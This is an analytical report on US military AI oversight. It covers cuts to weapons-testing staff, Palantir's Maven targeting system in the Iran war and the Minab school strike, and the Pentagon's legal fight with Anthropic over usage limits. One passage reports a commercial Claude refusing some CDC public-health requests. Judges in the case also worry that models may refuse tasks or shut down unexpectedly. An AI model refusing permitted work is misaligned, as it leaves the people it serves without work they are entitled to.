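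GAO's evidence does not show that the cuts have harmed anyone. Military Times notes that the auditors identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops undetected. Most of the evidence about workload comes from staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs and who had good reason to dislike the change, but they are also best placed to know which programmes nobody is following. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety this soon after the cuts, because a fault that nobody has looked for would not yet appear in any record.

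Hegseth's trade of one risk for another depends on knowing a weapon's faults. A commander who knows that a system fails in low sun can use it at noon. The department can field a weapon early with documented faults and accept the risk in return for speed, but if it hasn't found the faults, it can't tell how large a risk it has accepted.

Quade wrote in March 2026 that testers must be ready to assess autonomy and AI, among other new technologies, and that the work takes "deep and broad cutting-edge expertise". As of June 2026 his office was still analysing whether it had enough people.

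Outsiders can now check less of this for themselves. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had taken all its public reports off its website. The removal affects researchers and journalists, as well as smaller allied ministries that are considering the same weapons and have no comparable testers of their own, but it does not reduce what the Pentagon knows.

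### Expertise lost by decision

AI companies' pay and computing power explain much of why governments have few experts, but not why DOT&E lost staff. When Hegseth issued his memo, the office had filled more than four-fifths of its authorised civilian posts with people willing to work for government pay. The department then dismissed them or sent them back to their services. In the Responsible AI Division, officials who expected seven of ten posts to stay empty told GAO that restructuring was the reason, though they may also have had trouble finding candidates. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported GAO's findings that the department as a whole lost about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025 and did not consistently analyse the effect on its readiness.

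In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered the department to use special hiring and pay powers to bring technical talent into AI roles faster. Those powers could also fill testing and oversight posts, but the strategy's measures of success are speed of deployment, use and effect on missions. Managers with those targets have little reason to use one of their few hires on someone who may recommend delay.

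Losses of this kind are easier to reverse than a shortage caused by the market. Congress has already required the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. The department can reopen a post by memo, just as it closed it, but a new action officer will need time to learn what a dismissed one knew about a particular radar or missile.

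## The Maven Smart System and its private owner

The Pentagon office that had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts also manages the military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Commanders use it to find targets, choose weapons and follow the results of strikes. Palantir, a data-analysis company, owns the system, and the Pentagon pays for licences to use it.

### How Palantir came to own the system

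The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A Pentagon team of about 45 people set out to use software to identify people and vehicles in the video, with Google as an early partner.

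Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company withdrew in 2018. Palantir soon took over its role, while Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition firm Clarifai also won work. Toh and Mullins observe that the protest started a public debate about automating war, but much less debate about whether the military should outsource this kind of software at all.

The Maven Smart System, or Maven, grew out of that work. Toh and Mullins write that taxpayers paid for its development, but that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to US forces and their allies. In documents that CSIS reviewed, Palantir describes the system as "powered by the Palantir Platform". The military's targeting software is therefore built on the company's general product, which makes it hard to separate what the public paid for from what Palantir already had.

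In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, enough for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025, by extrapolating from Palantir's statement that the number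 doubles every six months.

### From sensor data to a strike

Maven first gathers data. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version to 179 sources in 2024, including drone and satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Many of these sources use incompatible formats, and analysts used to carry printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

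Image-recognition models then search the video and pictures for objects such as vehicles, and the system draws a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or corrects the object's label. The object appears on a shared map, along with friendly forces and information about civilians, and a user can select it as a target.

Next, the software looks for aircraft and other weapons that could strike the target and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to reach it. An officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and that people moved each detection by hand from one to the next.

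Maven uses commercial language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language, have it summarise intelligence reports or request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the classified networks where Maven runs, under a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An official at the same agency told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster.

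In these accounts, the language model works mainly on material that other parts of the system have already produced. A bad recommendation may therefore combine an old database entry, output from one company's image model and a summary from another company's language model, all displayed on Palantir's map.

The military's control differs from one part to the next:

| Part of Maven | Who supplies it | What the military has |
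|---|---|---|
| Platform and screens | Palantir | A licence to use them |
| Language models | Anthropic and other developers, through Palantir's software | Use under contract, and answers it can test |
| Image-recognition models | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and contractors | A government agency in charge of production, with its own images for testing |
| Data | Military sensors, data brokers and the open web | Its own sensor records, which it views and combines through Palantir's platform |
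| Updates | Palantir and the model developers | A policy of adopting new frontier models within 30 days |

A licence to use software doesn't normally include the right to read its source code. Even where the military owns the data, the platform's "ontology", the set of categories and relations it uses to classify things, determines how the system interprets them. For instance, the ontology may specify that a launcher belongs to a missile battery, or that a certain building is a barracks. An article in War on the Rocks warned that the Pentagon's rules for open systems cover only the technical connections between products, so vendors can keep control of these definitions. It acknowledged that the military may have to accept some vendor lock-in, but argued that officers should keep the power to change the definitions themselves.

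### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Officials have confirmed on the record that Maven played a large part in the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Stanley said in May that US forces used the system to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave Congress a total of over 13,500 strikes. His written account, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026), mentions neither Maven nor AI. According to DefenseScoop, he said in March that "advanced AI tools" reduced hours or days of work to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions, but he did not name the tools.

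The Pentagon also reported that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and that daily traffic with language models reached about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments these models read and write. Divided among CSIS's estimate of 80,000 users, that is 250,000 tokens each per day, about what Breaking Defense gives for one person using AI heavily to write code. The language models were therefore used heavily, but the figures do not show how much of that use was for targeting and how much was for routine paperwork. The Pentagon declined to give examples from the war.

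It is also unclear which company's model did what. CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions up to then. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Stanley swore in a court declaration that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had helped forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. Both accounts may be true, but Stanley made the declaration to help xAI resist a lawsuit over pollution from its data centres, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. A defence official's intervention in a supplier's lawsuit is also a sign that the military depends on that supplier.

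A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. The published record does not show how long anyone spent checking a target. The 86-second average doesn't measure this, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

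Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military inquiry: the school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and officers at Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry appeared to point to the US military. Later reports differ over how much of the blame belongs to AI:

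- Three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but those choosing the targets missed the note, and the systems involved did not exchange data. The Decoder took this account from the Los Angeles Times.
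- Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relayed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.
- Sources blamed humans and not AI in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

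These accounts can be reconciled. If a database still lists a school as part of a base, the software can recommend it as a target without any fault in its models, and a reviewer who sees the same outdated entry has little reason to object. Semafor similarly noted that public information showed the school and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer had to compare new images with old ones to notice the changes. An official report could settle the part of the dispute over whether people would have made that comparison with more time and less help from software.

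By late October, the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, although lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, a US official told the Associated Press (2026), yet more than 120 days later there was no final accounting. *Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares images might well have detected the new walls at Minab, but before its officers rely on such software, the command needs to know how often it misses a change.

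### What renting makes harder

The best public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. The Air Force Times repeated these figures after the Minab strike, but they can't show how accurate Maven was over Iran because both the models and the platform have changed since the data was collected.

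Each new or altered model needs its own testing, and the number of suppliers is growing. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems.

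Reconstructing a decision after a strike raises the same problem. An attacker's legal duty to take precautions depends largely on what commanders knew and could reasonably have checked. Just Security, a law journal, uses Minab to discuss how the law protects civilians when the intelligence behind a strike is wrong. A Maven inquiry needs the records that the invented ministry's investigators wanted, as well as the age of each source and any warnings the officer saw. The Pentagon can order its own intelligence agency to hand over a database entry, but it needs a contractual right or the company's cooperation to learn how Palantir's system produced a ranking or another company's system produced a summary. The press accounts contain no accusation that Palantir withheld records over Minab, and it is the Pentagon that has kept the findings from the public. The case therefore shows which records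 an investigation needs, but it does not show that renting the software blocked this one.

The evidence on changing suppliers is stronger, because the Pentagon has tried it. After a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that classified systems took so much integration work that he could not simply turn on other models. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

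Yet the language model should be the easiest part of Maven to replace. Palantir says that its software works with models from many developers, and the Pentagon has now cleared eight vendors. Replacing Palantir would be much harder. Every combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Stanley said in September that it had already replaced six to ten older systems. To leave, the military would have to reconnect hundreds of data feeds, retrain tens of thousands of people and write a new ontology while still using the old system every day. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir succeeded in making Maven the platform for all command and control, "that would lock them in for a decade."

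### Rebuilding public capacity

Toh and Mullins want the government to regain the ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure itself, starting with the data systems that models learn from and turn into battlefield intelligence. They accept that commercial technology can save money and free public resources for other work, and they don't propose a complete break with it. They also concede that their plan would be less efficient at first and would cost money before it produced anything. Mullins was a senior adviser to the deputy defence secretary from 2023 to 2025, according to the biographical note to her essay *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026), so she was at the Pentagon when it signed Maven's $480 million contract.

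They are sensible to start with data. If government staff ran the data feeds and wrote the definitions, the Pentagon could connect a second company's platform to the same data, compare the two and drop the worse one. It could also trace an old entry to its source without asking a supplier. The Los Angeles Times account of Minab supports this emphasis, since the crucial note existed but did not reach the people who needed it. But the fault there lay with the military's own databases and procedures rather than a rented model, so public ownership alone would not have saved the school. A former head of the Maven Smart System programme, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, similarly describes the military's data infrastructure struggling to support its ambitions. The government would have to get much better at managing data as well as take charge of it.

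In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that a different separation may be necessary, between military AI and commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. One of their reasons is that developers train these models on personal data about ordinary people, some of it scraped from the web or bought from brokers, which is also useful for surveillance and for choosing targets. Anyone with access to the models, including an enemy, might use them for those purposes. Keeping Claude out of Maven would not reduce this risk, so Khlaaf and her colleagues also want developers to remove personal data from training.

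Their other reason, security, applies directly to Maven. Attackers can recover training data or copy a model's behaviour by sending it many questions and studying the answers, without seeing its internal values. Classified networks keep an enemy from questioning the military's copy, but if that copy is a version of a commercial model, the enemy can look for weaknesses in the similar model sold to the public. An enemy would not have that opportunity with a model that the military trained for its own use and never sold.

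Maven might lose less than its admirers suppose if it gave up commercial language models. The most quoted evidence of its value comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the targeting performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarises the finding. The exercises took place before Palantir brought Claude to classified networks, so the gain came chiefly from image recognition and from having everything on one map. The military would lose the further fivefold increase in speed that the anonymous official described, along with the help in reading documents, and planners who have come to depend on these would feel the loss. Giving up commercial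 models also wouldn't free the Pentagon from Palantir, which could own a platform built entirely on purpose-made models.

### The case for buying

Maven already exists and works well enough for every command to want it, which counts against both proposals. Governments do not build frontier models, so a military that insists on owning everything goes without the best ones. Stanley argues in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that if the department pays for a licence, it need not worry about development, and the software can improve continually during the licence period. He thinks that continuing the old way is "the most risky course of action". With fighting under way, a better tool this year may save more lives than a government-owned tool five years from now.

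The military's record with custom software helps his case. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, uses the F-35 fighter as its example of software "done wrong". Engineers plan, test and deliver each new block of its main operating software in sequence, which can take years, so the aircraft adapts slowly to new threats. Project Maven's developers, by contrast, built prototypes, gave them to users and revised them continually, according to an early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, told DefenseScoop that Maven succeeded because it had so little structure around it, and she wondered whether becoming a formal programme would stifle it.

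This evidence is more relevant to how software should be developed than to who should own it. A private contractor, Lockheed Martin, builds the F-35, so the aircraft's troubles do not show that government engineers would have done worse. A small Pentagon team set Maven's direction in its early years, which supports the case for the in-house expertise that Toh and Mullins want to rebuild. The staffing result from the 18th Airborne Corps shows that the software saves labour, but an equally good platform under public ownership would save as much. The staffing result also measures only how quickly a unit can process targets, not how many of them were correct.

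The argument that licensing saves money is weaker than it looks. Licences spare the Pentagon the initial cost of development, but its fiscal 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. That is more than the $1.3 billion ceiling of the Maven contract through 2029, although the two sums do not cover the same things. A fair comparison would add the cost of leaving Palantir to the cost of staying, and weigh the total against an estimate for a government-run alternative.

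The failed attempt to replace Claude quickly is the most relevant evidence for the choice, because it tested lock-in under real conditions on the part of the system that should have been easiest to replace. It supports having the Pentagon keep several suppliers ready and own whatever connects them, which is close to what Toh and Mullins propose for data. It does not show that the Pentagon should write its own language models or map.

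A buyer can also bargain for terms other than ownership. *Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven, worth about $300 million, that keeps the data, encryption keys and servers under Polish control. Such terms make it harder for a supplier to withdraw the system or see how an army uses it, though they do not alone let the army inspect the code. The Pentagon is a far bigger customer and could ask for more when its contract ends in 2029, but each older system it retires before then leaves it with fewer alternatives if Palantir refuses.

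## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

Anthropic's usage policy set out what customers could do with Claude, the language model that the Pentagon found so hard to replace in Maven. Anthropic gave military customers more freedom than the public. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits. When the company refused, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

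### How the two sides fell out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the CDAO signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The two limits applied throughout, and Lin found no discussion of a supply chain risk in the government's records before the disagreement became public.

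The trouble began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI. Officials wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two, and in January Hegseth's AI strategy extended the demand to every AI supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December to March. The final stage took less than two weeks:

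- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or else use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits.
- 26 February: Amodei refused in a public letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.
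- 27 February: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.
- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal designation, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
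- 5 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What each side argued

Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the military needed unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose, and that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. Michael made the same case more calmly, saying that the military's rules could not be left "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins). On this view, Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits is making policy without being elected.

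Michael also objected on practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but having to call for an exception is still a constraint on the caller. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military simply by reserving control over lawful uses, even if it never intends sabotage.

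Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons by writing that frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, though he said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it still wanted the limits removed.

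### Which parts expertise could settle

Whether Claude can run a weapon reliably is a factual question that depends on how often it would attack the wrong target, and in what conditions. Anthropic knew more about this than the Pentagon did. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But only the Pentagon knew the sensors, the terrain and the enemy's tricks. As with the invented ministry's launcher-spotting software, estimating a useful error rate required facts from both.

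Even with an agreed error rate, someone would still have to decide how many wrong attacks are acceptable. That depends on how often human crews make the same mistake and on what an army loses by waiting for a person to decide. Engineers have no special authority on that question, and Hegseth was right that it belongs to people who answer to voters, but he would still have needed the error rate to decide it well.

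The surveillance limit had much less to do with the knowledge gap. Anthropic may know better than officials how much a model can infer from purchased data, and it warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But the law that lets agencies buy this data is public, and members of both parties in Congress have objected to the practice. Whether to allow it on a much larger scale is a political choice, and Amodei's opinion on that counts no more than any other citizen's.

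Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, so the dispute over authority was narrower than the public statements suggested. It concerned whether a company may refuse to sell its product for a particular lawful use, and whether the government may punish it for refusing.

### Could the Pentagon have checked?

The Pentagon had the access it needed to test Claude's reliability. According to Lin, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. An installed model does not change, so the results stay valid until the Pentagon replaces it.

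Testers could check the claim about weapons by putting Claude in control of a simulated weapon, feeding it recordings from real operations and counting the wrong attacks. Rarer errors would take more runs to detect. If Claude made an error in one of every 100 engagements on average, 300 independent runs would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one error. To show with the same confidence that the error rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an error.

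If Claude's errors were common, fairly little testing would therefore have been enough to confirm that it was unreliable, but proving it fit for use would have taken a lot. The simulation would also have had to resemble combat, including an enemy trying to fool the model. The services have their own testers, so the Pentagon could have started testing even after the cuts to DOT&E, but it could hardly have finished within Hegseth's thirty-day target for new models.

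The Pentagon showed little interest in Anthropic's concerns about reliability. By Amodei's account, it did not accept the company's offer to work together on making the models more reliable. At the February meeting, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them. That was poor evidence that the other vendors' models were any better, since those vendors may have tested less or preferred not to tell a customer bad news. Amodei's public letter contained no error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far Claude fell short of being reliable enough.

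Punishing Anthropic may make it harder for the government to find faults in AI models, because it learns about those faults partly from the models' developers. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told Lin's court that the measures would chill professional debate about AI's risks. Other suppliers saw Anthropic lose contracts after describing its model's limits, so they have a reason to disclose less about the limits of their own.

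### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case about an older procurement law, along with the challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

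Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. She held that the older law concerns covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. She also noted that the government's explanation kept changing. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain harmful changes. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model already running on Pentagon systems.

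The D.C. Circuit, however, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed the kind of risk the 2018 Act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

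His worry applies even if no one at Anthropic deliberately disables the model, because its training can also lead it to refuse a task. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic arranged a fix. The Pentagon can test for such refusals, but it can't try every request that might arise in a war.

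At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered much the same point by noting that every supplier's model is a black box, which the government conceded. If the Pentagon can't rule out hidden faults planted by a hostile developer, it also can't rule out faults that a friendly developer overlooked, so its best argument against trusting Anthropic also supports Anthropic's case for keeping people in control of weapons.

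The rulings concern different laws and can both remain in effect. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems, including those that contractors supply, but it cannot stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Lin has also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by mid-November. Seventeen former officials from both parties filed a brief supporting the request, in which they warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

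### How long replacement took

The 180 days ran out at the start of September. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department expected to finish the move within weeks. The doubts that Toh and Mullins raised in late October rested partly on reports from March. Lin's order of 26 March may also have made the deadline less urgent.

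The Pentagon approved other models much faster than it switched to them. Eight vendors had clearance by 1 May, but four months later the Pentagon was still running classified work on Claude. Seven months is quick for defence procurement. Those months included the war with Iran, in which American forces reportedly kept using Claude.

Officials acted as if they still needed the company. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, a Pentagon intelligence agency, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin's suspension was in force by then, but so was the designation under the 2018 Act.

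Anthropic also depended on the Pentagon, though less. It told Lin's court that the measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. A company with enough civilian customers could afford to refuse on those terms, but a smaller supplier that relied on defence contracts probably could not, even if it had good reason to doubt its product.

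### What OpenAI and the others signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post on 27 February. It had negotiated the terms in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis in Lawfare, examined the parts that OpenAI made public. The published terms let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes and address weapons and surveillance by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies.

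After protests from employees and a boycott by users, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using the company's services.

| | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's terms, as it described them in March 2026 |
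|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Subject to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Basis of the limits | The company's usage policy | Laws and policies that the government interprets |
| Technical control | None once the model is installed | Models stay in the cloud, where OpenAI monitors use and can update its filters |

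Anthropic's limits were firmer than OpenAI's, but it could not enforce them because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and the monitoring built into Claude Gov could not block a request. OpenAI accepted softer wording but says that it keeps control of access and can check for itself that its limits are followed. If that is right, the Pentagon blacklisted a company partly for fear that it would interfere in operations, then signed with one that has more power to interfere. The arrangement may not last. Hegseth's strategy calls for models without such constraints, and Altman told his staff that he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

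Other companies also made agreements with the Pentagon. Toh and Mullins link to a Guardian report from late April on a classified deal with Google, and judge that the new agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the portal where the dispute had started, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

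### Governing by contract

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, objects to what she calls "regulation by contract", regardless of which company's wording is better. Unlike a statute, which is debated publicly and binds everyone, a contract binds only the parties, who can change it in private. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, revised limits on military surveillance within days and announced the change on social media.

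She also doubts that a supplier could enforce the limits if the Pentagon broke them. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects must usually keep working and seek compensation later, so a ruling may come months or years after the disputed use. Many AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts outside the main procurement rules, which give the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the military through another firm's platform, as Claude did through Palantir's, some of the terms are in a private agreement between the two companies. The supplier can cancel, but only after the limits have been broken, and the reported plan to use the law to keep Claude suggests that it may not be able to cancel at all.

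The word "intentionally" gives the government further room, because a unit that sweeps up thousands of Americans' messages while searching for a foreign agent's contacts can say it did not intentionally conduct domestic surveillance. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines the published clause against Supreme Court precedent and concludes that OpenAI's claim appears to be wrong. If so, a later secretary who relaxed the policy on autonomous weapons would also relax the contract's limits on them.

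Daniel Castro reached a similar conclusion while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, he argues that Congress should set the legal boundaries for military AI and that the Pentagon should publish a doctrine on human control and auditing. Limits set by Congress would answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, because elected legislators would have written them, but they would also take the decision away from him.

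The case for contracts is that they are the only binding tool now in use for limiting what a military customer does with a particular model. General law still applies, including the Constitution and the law of armed conflict, but little of it was written with AI in mind. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and a defence secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's own AI policies. Contracts can also influence a system's design before anyone deploys it. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues that a buyer can do this by turning legal aims into technical requirements.

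This reply is strongest for terms that bind the company. The Pentagon can demand test results, notice of changes and a list of known faults, and withhold payment until it receives them. These terms would narrow the knowledge gap, and the government has strong reason to enforce them. Terms that limit the government's own conduct are weaker, because the government also interprets them and can punish the company for insisting on them.

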